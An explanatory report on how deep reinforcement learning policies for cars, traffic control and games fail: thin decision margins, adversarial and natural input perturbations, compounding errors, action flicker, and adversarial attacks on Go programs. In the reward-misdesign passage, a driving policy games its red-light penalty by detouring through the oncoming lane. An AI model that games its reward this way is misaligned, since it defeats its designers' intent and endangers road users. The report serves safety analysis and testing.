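# Safety risks of deep reinforcement learning in vehicles, traffic and control systems: weaknesses that tests miss

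## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and what is its decision boundary?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions. The network acts, usually in a simulator, a scoring rule grades the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with good results more likely. Such networks now help to drive cars and to set speed limits on motorways. They choose well most of the time. But near the places where the chosen action changes, a slight or unusual change in the input can switch the choice, and a network can pass many ordinary tests while still having dangerous places of this kind.

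### A car behind a stopped vehicle

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. For example, when a car approaches a stopped vehicle on a straight road, its policy might choose ten times a second whether to brake or keep speed. The state is the actual situation, here the distance to the stopped vehicle and the car's speed. The observation is what the sensors report of that state, which may be incomplete or slightly off. After each action, the simulator returns a reward, a number that scores the result, such as minus 100 for a collision or a small deduction for braking earlier than necessary.

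*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller similar to this one, but with a pedestrian who may step into the road instead of a stopped vehicle. The network takes fifteen numbers as input, which give the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. It picks one of four actions: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared.

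A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, because the collision comes seconds after the decision that caused it. The Q-value deals with this delay. It is the network's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. The quantity it estimates is

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows the policy after that.

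E stands for the average over random outcomes, such as whether the pedestrian crosses. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision 35 decisions ahead (three and a half seconds) counts as about minus 70 instead of minus 100. Once the network has a Q-value for each action, the policy is to take the action with the highest one.

Training relies on the Bellman equation: if the estimates are right, the Q-value of braking now equals the reward for this step plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. After each simulated step, the algorithm computes the difference between the two sides and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Collisions are rare in the simulated record, and Chae and colleagues found that their policy did not converge unless they stored collisions separately and mixed some into every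 round of training.

Steering angle and acceleration are continuous, so a policy that outputs them cannot choose an action by comparing the Q-values of a few options. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses the common solution, a pair of networks called the actor and the critic. The actor outputs steering and acceleration, the critic estimates the Q-value of that output, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) likewise treats braking as a real-valued action. The output of such a policy can change gradually from light to hard braking, with no boundary where it switches, although a very steep change does much the same harm as a switch. Some choices, such as whether to pass on the left or the right, remain discrete whatever the output format.

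Some policies with a fixed list of actions don't compute Q-values. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trains a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, that chooses among 13 steering angles and 7 accelerations by giving each a probability. Such a policy still switches between preferred actions, and the switch happens where the most probable action changes.

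### Why a network, and why a simulator

A table could hold the Q-values, with one row per state, but fifteen inputs with ten levels each would need 10¹⁵ rows, and any car would visit only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose weights are shared by all states, so what it learns at 30 metres also shapes its estimate at 31. This sharing is the reason for using a network, but it is also where the safety problems start, because the Q-value at any input that training never visited is an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

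Policies gain their experience in simulators because trial and error on a public road would cause real collisions. Simulators are also fast. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their two networks on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days, using a single graphics processor. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a simulator that runs 1.3 million steps per second, counting each simulated road user separately. These programs are fast partly because they represent traffic as a list of objects with positions and speeds, and omit camera images. Sisask and colleagues concede that their training assumes perfect observation, which no real car has. The difference between the simulator and the world in which the policy acts is called the simulation gap.

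### Learning from reward and learning from drivers

The main alternative is imitation learning, in which the network is trained on recordings of human driving and learns to output what the human did in each situation. Nobody has to write a reward, but the only training signal against collisions is that human drivers mostly avoid them. Small errors can also take the car into situations that the recordings don't cover, where the network has no example to copy.

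In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy meets the consequences of its own mistakes during training, including collisions, but it learns only what the reward encourages. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy told to reach a destination safely may do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They trained policies by self-play, in which every simulated road user runs a copy of the same network. The reward was plus 1 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among replayed recordings of human traffic, the policy trained this way caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, compared with 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings. When self-play training also encouraged the policy to resemble 30 minutes of human driving, the figure fell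 to 0.7%.

Using over 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, Lu and colleagues at Waymo had already found that adding a simple safety reward to imitation cut failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38%. Both results come from simulations in which other road users follow their recorded paths and cannot react. They suggest why developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but the combined policy is still a network with points where its chosen action changes.

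### The boundary as a picture

In the stopped-vehicle example, each state can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the distance to the vehicle on the horizontal axis and the car's speed on the vertical axis. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. The stopping distances for all speeds form a curve. A car to the left of the curve is too close to stop at its speed and will hit the vehicle whatever it does, while a car to the right still has room to stop.

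We can now colour each point by the action the policy chooses there. A sensible policy brakes in one region, which covers the curve and extends slightly to its right, and keeps speed beyond it. The line where the colours meet is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the policy's preferred action changes. The two actions have equal Q-values there. With fifteen inputs instead of two, the boundary is a fourteen-dimensional surface, which cannot be drawn and may be irregular. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) traces doubts about the boundary's stability to the highly irregular functions that deep networks learn.

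The stopping curve is different from the decision boundary, though the terms are easy to confuse. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "boundary state" for a state from which some next states lead inevitably to an unsafe one. Whether a state fits this definition depends on brakes and distances, while the network determines the decision boundary. The car's safety depends on where the decision boundary lies relative to the stopping curve.

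The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in a state. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. With 60 metres left, the true gap is tiny, because keeping speed for another tenth of a second uses up only 2 metres. With 41 metres left, the same choice leaves 39, which is too few to stop, so the true gap is about 70 points, the discounted penalty for the collision. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) contrasts this with image classification, where training typically penalises all wrong labels alike, even though some wrong actions are far worse than others.

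*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) states that when the gap in value between two actions is small, an agent is more likely to confuse them but loses less by doing so, and that the reverse holds when the gap is large. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy problem in which an agent can either eat cake, which brings a reward now and a risk of harm later, or abstain. Abstaining is better by only a small amount, ε, so an error of ε in the estimates is enough to flip the choice. But the gap measures only the loss from a single mistake followed by perfect decisions. In the cake problem, an agent that makes the same mistake every time loses up to twice as much. For the car, the difference can be far bigger. Keeping speed at 50 metres loses almost nothing if the following decisions are right, but five such decisions in a row bring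 the car to the stopping curve.

A failure region is a set of situations in which the policy's actions lead to an unsafe outcome. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define a version for single decisions as the set of all inputs, within a chosen range, for which the network outputs an unsafe action, such as "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. They note that failures often form structured regions rather than isolated points.

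Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped such a region in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each test sets the car's starting position and speed. In 56 of 100,000 random starts, the car failed to reach the flag within 200 steps. These failures clustered around position −0.3 at near-zero speed, although the testers had expected the hardest starts to be at about −0.5. The fault lay in this network, not the task, because other policies could reach the flag from the same starts.

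A failure region does not have to lie near the decision boundary. A network can score a wrong action much higher than the correct one in states far from the boundary, and in many states on the boundary either action would be acceptable.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

If the car hits the stopped vehicle, the policy could have been wrong in at least three ways, and the crash alone does not show which.

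The boundary may be in the wrong place. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, but the policy starts to brake at 35 metres, the car hits the vehicle ahead at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). This can happen even with perfect sensors, and replaying the same approach in an accurate simulator will reproduce the crash.

The boundary may also be in a defensible place but too close to common states. Suppose the policy brakes at 42 metres, which leaves enough room to stop, but the distance sensor reads 3 metres too long. The car is then only 39 metres away when it brakes, and it can't stop in time. This policy never crashes when its inputs are exact, but its margin is too small. The margin is the smallest change of input that moves a state across the decision boundary. Every such approach passes through a true distance of 41 metres, where the margin is only 1 metre.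 Everett and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a robot that sees a moving obstacle slightly out of position. The robot heads for space that looks empty and hits the obstacle.

The remaining possible cause is a reward that scores the wrong thing, in which case the network may have learned its task very well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published reward functions for driving and compared the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher score. In a subtler case, Sisask and colleagues penalised running a red light only at a line across the incoming lane, and the policy learned to go round the line through the oncoming lane. They attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre. More training would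 not fix such a fault and might well entrench it.

The rest of this report is about misplaced decision boundaries and thin margins, and it considers the reward only where it causes one or the other. For example, if a simulator has perfect sensors and the reward penalizes early braking, the optimal policy brakes at the last possible moment, which puts the decision boundary right against the stopping curve. Chae and colleagues added slight measurement noise, and the car in their study usually stopped about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. They note that changing the reward's weights would change that distance.

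### Where such policies are in use

Road vehicles are the most prominent application. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) names Waymo and Tesla among the companies that use reinforcement learning in their cars. On an interstate near Nashville, learned policies help set the speed limits that drivers see on overhead signs. Lin and colleagues list robot control and other forms of traffic control as applications, and Korkmaz mentions biotechnology and automated financial systems. Marzari and colleagues report growing interest in energy systems too, but judge that the lack of firm guarantees about behaviour still limits deployment in high-stakes settings.

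## How can a small change in input lead to a crash?

A small change in input can push the observation across a decision boundary, so that the policy picks a different action. That action can put the car in a state it would not otherwise have reached, from which it can no longer avoid a collision. Usually at least one of these steps does not happen, and the change does not cause a crash.

### The distance to the boundary

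Suppose a car is 30 metres from a stopped vehicle and its network correctly prefers braking. Let D be the Q-value of braking minus the Q-value of keeping speed. At the current reading, D is positive and equals the action gap. If the range sensor reads too long, the obstacle appears further away and D shrinks. At D = 0 the preferred action changes. If D falls at a steady rate as the reading grows, the distance to that point is

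margin ≈ action gap ÷ slope of the Q-value difference.

Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1 and the true range is 30 metres. D is the network's estimated value of braking minus its estimated value of keeping speed, and at 30 metres it is 0.10, so the policy brakes. The range reading enters the network as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 metres, and D falls by 5 per unit of this input. D therefore reaches zero when the reading is too high by 0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.02, or 2 metres, and the policy keeps speed at any reading above 32 metres.

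A margin can be thin because the gap is small, which is often harmless, or because the slope is steep. A steep slope is more worrying because the margin can be thin even when the network rates braking as far better. For example, a gap of 0.50 with a slope of 25 gives the same 2 metres.

The formula estimates the margin but does not guarantee it, because it treats the network as a straight line near the current input. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the same quotient for networks that sort inputs into classes, but keeps the approximation error in the calculation, and that error can shrink the gap and bring the boundary closer. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, studied policies for Atari video games and found the straight-line approximation inaccurate for a closely related measure. They also note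 that a strongly curved function can change quickly even where its slope is small.

### Why many inputs make it worse

Suppose a camera image of 10,000 pixels replaces the range sensor. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and D has a slope of only 0.01 for each pixel. No single pixel can flip the action, because its brightness would have to change by 10, ten times its full range. But if every pixel moves by 0.001 in whichever direction lowers D, D falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.10, which closes the same gap. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so 0.001 is about a quarter of one level.

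*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives a general rule for estimating the margin, the smallest input change that can flip a network's decision. If every input may change by up to the same amount, the margin is roughly the gap between the two choices' scores divided by the sum of the absolute slopes of that gap with respect to each input. That sum tends to grow with the number of inputs.

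However, the changes must have the right signs. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel and D typically shifts by about 0.001, a hundredth of what the flip requires. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that someone computes to make the policy choose wrongly, so its signs are not random like those of ordinary noise. Natural perturbations, such as glare, blur or sensor drift, probably fall somewhere in between, because they move many pixels together but nothing aligns them with the network's slopes.

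Some directions of input change are much worse than others. In a high-sensitivity direction, an unusually small step changes which action the policy prefers. Korkmaz formally defines it as the direction in which a step of fixed length leaves the Q-value of the originally preferred action furthest below that of the new best action. The numbers above are only illustrative, and the sensitivity of trained policies has to be measured.

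### From a flipped action to a collision

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared, harder than in the earlier example. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it stops 5 metres short of an obstacle 30 metres away. If the action first flips to "keep speed" for half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it brakes and has only 20 left. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = √80, or about 9 metres per second (32 km/h).

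Whether the car crashes depends on how long the flip lasts. At ten decisions per second, each wrong decision uses up 2 metres of the distance to the obstacle. The car still stops in time after one or two wrong decisions in a row, but after three it hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second, and after five at 9 metres per second.

A half-second flip takes more than a 2-metre error, because the car moves 2 metres closer with each decision. If the boundary is one clean line at 32 metres, the reading must be wrong by just over 2 metres at the first decision and just over 10 metres at the fifth. A constant error of 3 metres would only delay braking until the car was 29 metres away, which still leaves enough room to stop. Longer flips are more plausible where the boundary is irregular and the car passes through a pocket of states in which the network keeps the car at speed, or where the disturbance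 changes from frame to frame, as an attacker's can.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the policy chooses an action based on the true state s, and the next state depends on s and that action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, change the policy's input to a disturbed state s̃. This state comes from a set B(s) of allowed disturbances, for example all positions within the sensor's error. The policy chooses its action based on s̃, but the next state still depends on the true state s. In their example, a car drives into a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong. The "adversary" in this model can be a person or the worst measurement error the sensor might make.

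For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

A small change in input can lead to a crash because the policy π chooses its action from the altered input s̃, while the next state s′ follows from the true state s and that action. The worst-case value of a state is V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) ], where B(s) is the set of altered inputs allowed in state s, r is the reward, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. Since V(s′) is also a worst-case value, the equation accounts for altered inputs at every step, including those whose effects build up over time.

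Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated application of this equation converges, so one can in principle compute how badly a given policy might do. Finding the best policy is harder. They show that sometimes no policy is best in every state, and that a partly random policy can beat every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without disturbance gets no reward under attack, while one that ignores its input and acts at random still gets some.

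The value a policy loses to the worst disturbance is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed disturbance makes to its action probabilities. This result supports training methods that keep a policy's output steady under small input changes, but the bound is too loose to certify a car. With γ at 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the total loss can never exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if disturbances shift the probabilities by less than about 1%. If a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a disturbance that changes its action in even one state shifts the probabilities by 100%, which makes the bound uninformative.

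Disturbances short of the worst case also matter. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) points out that when a disturbance follows a fixed rule, even a partly random one, the policy faces the familiar problem of acting on incomplete information. A sensor with a steady drift is closer to this case than to an attack, and a policy that uses earlier readings may be able to estimate the drift.

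*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) keeps the same set-up and treats the attacker as a second decision-maker, whose reward is the negative of the policy's. During training, the policy acts on the disturbed observation, but the Q-value updates use the true state. This is easy in a simulator but much harder on a road, where the true state is not available.

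### Why most flips are harmless

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical when the choice of action matters a great deal. On an empty stretch of motorway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up or slows down a little, or drifts slightly to one side. They contrast this with a vehicle directly ahead braking hard, when only one response will do. In their definition, a state is critical if the Q-value of the best action exceeds the average Q-value over all actions by more than a chosen threshold.

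A driving state is critical when an action taken in it can't be reversed, such as driving past the last point at which the car can still stop. It is also critical when the action can be reversed but leaves too little time to recover, as when a car pulls out to overtake and the gap in oncoming traffic closes.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unevenly dangerous moments are spread. They replaced an agent's choices with random actions for a set number of steps and recorded how much reward it lost. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, a single random action usually made little difference, while sixteen in a row usually did damage. They then estimated how many random actions the agent could absorb at each moment. The 5% of moments with the lowest estimates contained 47% of the agent's losses. These results come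 from a game and may not carry over to roads. Random actions are also a mild test, because a biased sensor can push the policy towards the same wrong action every time.

Huang and colleagues define critical states using the network's own Q-values, so the network may misjudge which states are critical. They give the example of a car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical. Grushin and colleagues saw something similar in the game Pong, where an agent that scored over 20 of a possible 21 points still appeared to underrate the importance of some situations. Such errors are especially dangerous because, under the margin formula, when the true gap is large but the network's estimate of it is small, the margin is likely to be thin exactly where a flip does the most harm.

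### Errors that compound and errors that feedback corrects

A wrong action also changes what the policy observes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this for a policy that imitates an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, it makes about Tε initial mistakes over T decisions. Each one may lead to unfamiliar situations in which it keeps failing for up to T more steps, so the total can reach T²ε. For one minute of driving at ten decisions per second, with ε at 1 in 10,000, this means up to 36 mistakes instead of 0.06.

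The extra cost grows more slowly if the policy has learned to act well in the states that its own mistakes lead to. If it errs with probability ε at each step in those states, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost when an expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small.

A reinforcement learning policy trains on its own mistakes, but as it improves it stops visiting many states, and it can behave poorly in them. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid, and then started the game with one line already filled. This should have made the game slightly easier, but the agent's reward fell about tenfold.

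Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested simulated walking robots by letting one trained policy take over in the middle of another's successful run. Policies for a two-legged humanoid trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests and in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO policies. Each had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell while trying to return to it. Policies trained to withstand small disturbances of their input also failed most of these takeovers. For a four-legged robot, which is far harder to tip over, the PPO failure rate rose only from 1.0% to 3.5%. The risk therefore depends on the machine's physics as well as the network, and by the same reasoning a car should be easier to recover from an error at walking pace than at motorway speed.

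Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The recordings may fit two different systems, and the action that steadies one can destabilise the other. In their simulated example, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy. The result covers methods that learn only from recordings, including reinforcement learning from a fixed data set, but it does not hold if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations, which fits this exception.

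Feedback usually corrects a small input error. For example, if one range reading is wrong and the next is right, the policy brakes a tenth of a second late and the car stops 2 metres closer to the obstacle. This works as long as the car can still stop in time, the new reading is accurate and the policy acts correctly in the slightly unusual state that the late braking creates.

Feedback can also amplify an error. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of robots trained in simulation, suggests that motor controllers which react strongly to small deviations can push a robot further from the states it met in training. Letting the policy decide less often reduced the resulting oscillations, because the joints had time to settle between commands. In a car, however, deciding less often also makes each wrong decision last longer. At two decisions per second, a single flip already lasts half a second, as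 long as the one that caused the crash above.

### Flickering between actions

When an observation is near the boundary between two actions, sensor noise can push it back and forth across that boundary, making the policy alternate between them. In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated motorway car that kept switching between lane changes and speed changes for no good reason. They argue that developers often overlook the problem because they judge policies by total reward. Similar switching can happen outside the policy. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian ahead.

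Shamass (2026) explains in *ZAPS-DA* why training may not remove the flicker in a controller's commands. A vehicle is heavy and responds slowly, so rapidly alternating commands move it almost exactly as their average would. Smooth and jerky control therefore have nearly the same Q-values, and the reward does not favour smooth control.

By the same argument, flicker is dangerous when the average action is wrong. If the car alternates between full braking and none, it slows by only 4 metres per second squared on average and needs 50 metres to stop. If the flicker began 30 metres from the obstacle and lasted all the way, the car would hit it at nearly 13 metres per second, faster than after the half-second flip.

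Attempts to reduce flicker can cause other problems. Chen and colleagues tried a small penalty for every change of action, which reduced flicker in one driving task but backfired in another. They had more success with an added component that learns when to keep the previous action. Shamass trained a second network to imitate a smoothed version of the first one's actions, which cut steering jitter at least fourteenfold in one simulator without a significant change in crashes. An ordinary smoothing filter delays the response, and one strong enough to make the steering equally steady lagged by 0.84 seconds. With the same lag in braking, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 17 metres before it began to slow. In a car-following task, Shamass's method reduced failures from 2.0% to 0.7%, but over 150 runs that is a drop from three failures to one.

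### Many copies of one policy

Every car in a fleet that runs the same software has the same decision boundary, so an input that flips the action in one car will flip it in all of them. Suppose that low sun dazzles 1,000 drivers on the same evening, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious misjudgement that leads to a crash. The expected number of crashes is one, and more than five would be very unlikely. Suppose instead that 1,000 cars share one policy, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in such light. The expected number is still one, but there is now a 99.9% chance of no crashes and a 0.1% chance of a thousand.

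Real fleets fall between these extremes, because cars encounter the same glare at different speeds, distances and angles. But because the cars still share a boundary, a second copy of the policy can't serve as a backup for the first if both receive the same input, and an attacker who finds one effective perturbation can reuse it. A single software update can also repair every car.

It is less clear whether separately trained policies would fail independently. Korkmaz cites an earlier finding that policies trained on different games have similar high-sensitivity directions, which suggests that changing the network may not remove a weakness. In partial contrast, Lan and colleagues found that walking-robot policies trained with the same algorithm, differing only in their random starting point, settled into almost entirely separate sets of states. Neither result comes from vehicles, so a manufacturer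 that relies on two different networks to back each other up would have to test whether they fail on the same inputs.

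## How common are weak points in trained policies, and does robust training remove them?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from games, where a researcher can disturb a policy's input by a known amount, replay the game many times and measure the damage by the score. The Atari policies in the experiments below all had high-sensitivity directions, and Go programs far stronger than any human have failure regions that a weak player can exploit. Robust training protects a policy against the kind of disturbance the training targets, but often protects it much less against other kinds.

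### One pattern that works in many states

In 2017, two groups independently showed that tiny computed changes to the screen could ruin policies that played Atari games well (Huang et al.; Kos and Song). Both used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction does harm, as in the 10,000-pixel example above. Later attacks search for the smallest change that changes the policy's action. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and a variant, the elastic-net attack, is also designed to alter few pixels.

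Such attacks normally compute a new change for every frame. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a single change could work for a whole game. Games have no labels for the correct action in each state, so Korkmaz defined sensitivity by the effect on the score, not by whether the action changes. A direction of change is highly sensitive if a small step along it sharply lowers the expected total reward, while a random step of the same length has little effect.

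In six Atari games, Korkmaz picked a random moment in one episode, computed a change to the frame that flips the policy's action there, scaled it to a fixed magnitude and added the same pattern to every frame of a different episode. Damage runs from 0, the policy's normal score, to 1, the score from always taking the worst action. Random noise of the same magnitude caused damage of 0.03 to 0.08. The pattern computed with the elastic-net attack caused damage of 0.52 (in TimePilot) to 1.00 (in Pong). Patterns computed in one game and added to another caused damage of 0.31 to 0.99.

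The results depend a good deal on the choice of attack. When Korkmaz computed the patterns with the Carlini–Wagner attack, transferring them to another game had almost no effect in three of the six games. Random noise is also a weak comparison, since most of its effects cancel out. Some of the damage might come from adding any coherent pattern to a screen that never varied in training. Testing structured patterns unrelated to any policy would help to settle this.

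In the game JamesBond, changes tailored to each frame did damage of 0.10, while one fixed pattern did 0.61. The tailored changes pushed the policy towards different actions from moment to moment, whereas the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same one, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the player got stuck. A constant bias can therefore do more harm than errors optimised separately for each frame, just as five wrong decisions in a row are worse for a braking car than five scattered ones.

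Korkmaz attributes this to different networks learning to rely on the same visual features in the games, which help a policy score but change under tiny disturbances.

### Ordinary changes to the picture

An attacker who adds a computed pattern needs access to the policy's input. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tried six changes that need no knowledge of the network: brightness and contrast, blur, a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of a pixel or two, compression artefacts, and a slight change of perspective. Korkmaz measured how different each altered picture looked using a distance that is based on an image-recognition network's responses and tracks human judgements of similarity. The distance between identical pictures is 0.

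The table compares the Carlini–Wagner attack with the change of perspective. Damage is the share of the score lost, relative to the lowest possible score.

| Game | Damage, computed attack | Visual distance | Damage, perspective change | Visual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.066 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.262 | 0.87 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.613 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
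| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.271 | 0.97 | 0.042 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.134 | 0.62 | 0.044 |

Six natural changes were each compared with the computed attack in five games, giving 30 comparisons. The natural change altered the picture less than the attack did in 27 of them and did at least as much damage in 24, although many of the differences in damage are smaller than the standard errors. Moving the BankHeist screen by one pixel in each direction cut the policy's score by 98.5%.

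The comparison is not quite even, because the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the numerical size of the change, not its visual distance. An attack designed to look inconspicuous would presumably do better on that measure. Korkmaz also chose the strength of each natural change separately for each game, and some were not slight. In Riverraid, the brightness setting multiplies every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns everything below about 115 on the usual 0–255 scale black. Still, these policies failed without anyone computing a weakness, and that matters more for a car than the result of this comparison.

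### Finding the sensitive direction of a whole run

An average score doesn't show which parts of the input a policy is sensitive to. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz describes a method for identifying them. It uses a gradient to look for the high-sensitivity directions defined earlier, because searching every direction in every state would take too long.

First, a standard formula called softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, with higher probabilities for higher Q-values. The cost of an input is then

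J = −log(probability of the originally preferred action).

The gradient g of this cost with respect to the input points in the direction in which that action loses probability fastest. Korkmaz computed it for every state that a policy visited over ten episodes and combined the results into one matrix:

L(S) = average of g gᵀ over the set S of visited states.

The leading eigenvector G of this matrix is the unit vector that maximizes the average of (G · g)², so it is the direction that lines up best with the sensitivities of the whole run. G has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. In Pong, the image highlights the strip where the player's paddle moves.

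To compare two runs, Korkmaz takes the leading direction G′ from a second set of states S′ and asks how much of the first run's sensitivity it captures:

Λ(S′, S) = (G′ᵀ L(S) G′) ÷ (Gᵀ L(S) G).

Λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy has two inputs, and in the first run its average squared sensitivity is 9 along one input and 1 along the other, with no correlation between them. Λ is 1 if the second run has the same leading direction, and 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11, if the leading direction is along the other input.

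| Game | Second undisturbed run | Carlini–Wagner attack | Blur | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The first column is the baseline, because even two undisturbed runs differ by chance, and in Pong they differ a lot. With blur or rotation, the figure falls well below the baseline in all four games, so the policy's main weakness on blurred images is not its main weakness on clear ones. A developer who looked for a camera policy's main weakness in good weather and trained it away could miss the one that matters in rain.

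The method can miss dangerous inputs because its gradient weights the slope of each rival action by that action's probability. A state with a large action gap thus contributes little, even if the slope is steep. The states that contribute most are those where the policy's top actions are almost equally probable, and switching between them often does no harm. The image shows which inputs easily change the policy's action, but finding the dangerous ones would also require a measure of how much each decision matters.

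### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

Go is a good test of whether much stronger policies still have such faults, because the best Go programs play far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player, so KataGo always received the true board position. They trained the attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network when planning its moves.

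The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which tricked KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

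Yet amateurs can beat this attacker. It wins only by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo plays badly, which KataGo's own training games presumably seldom reached because no competent player would aim for them. The same attack worked unchanged on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But attackers trained against newer versions still found ways to win. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it searched 65,536.

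Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence and two others. They trained an attacker against the May 2024 version of KataGo, after its developer had added still more training positions. The attacker won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games at the same search setting. Training that attacker took about a quarter as much computing power as the defence.

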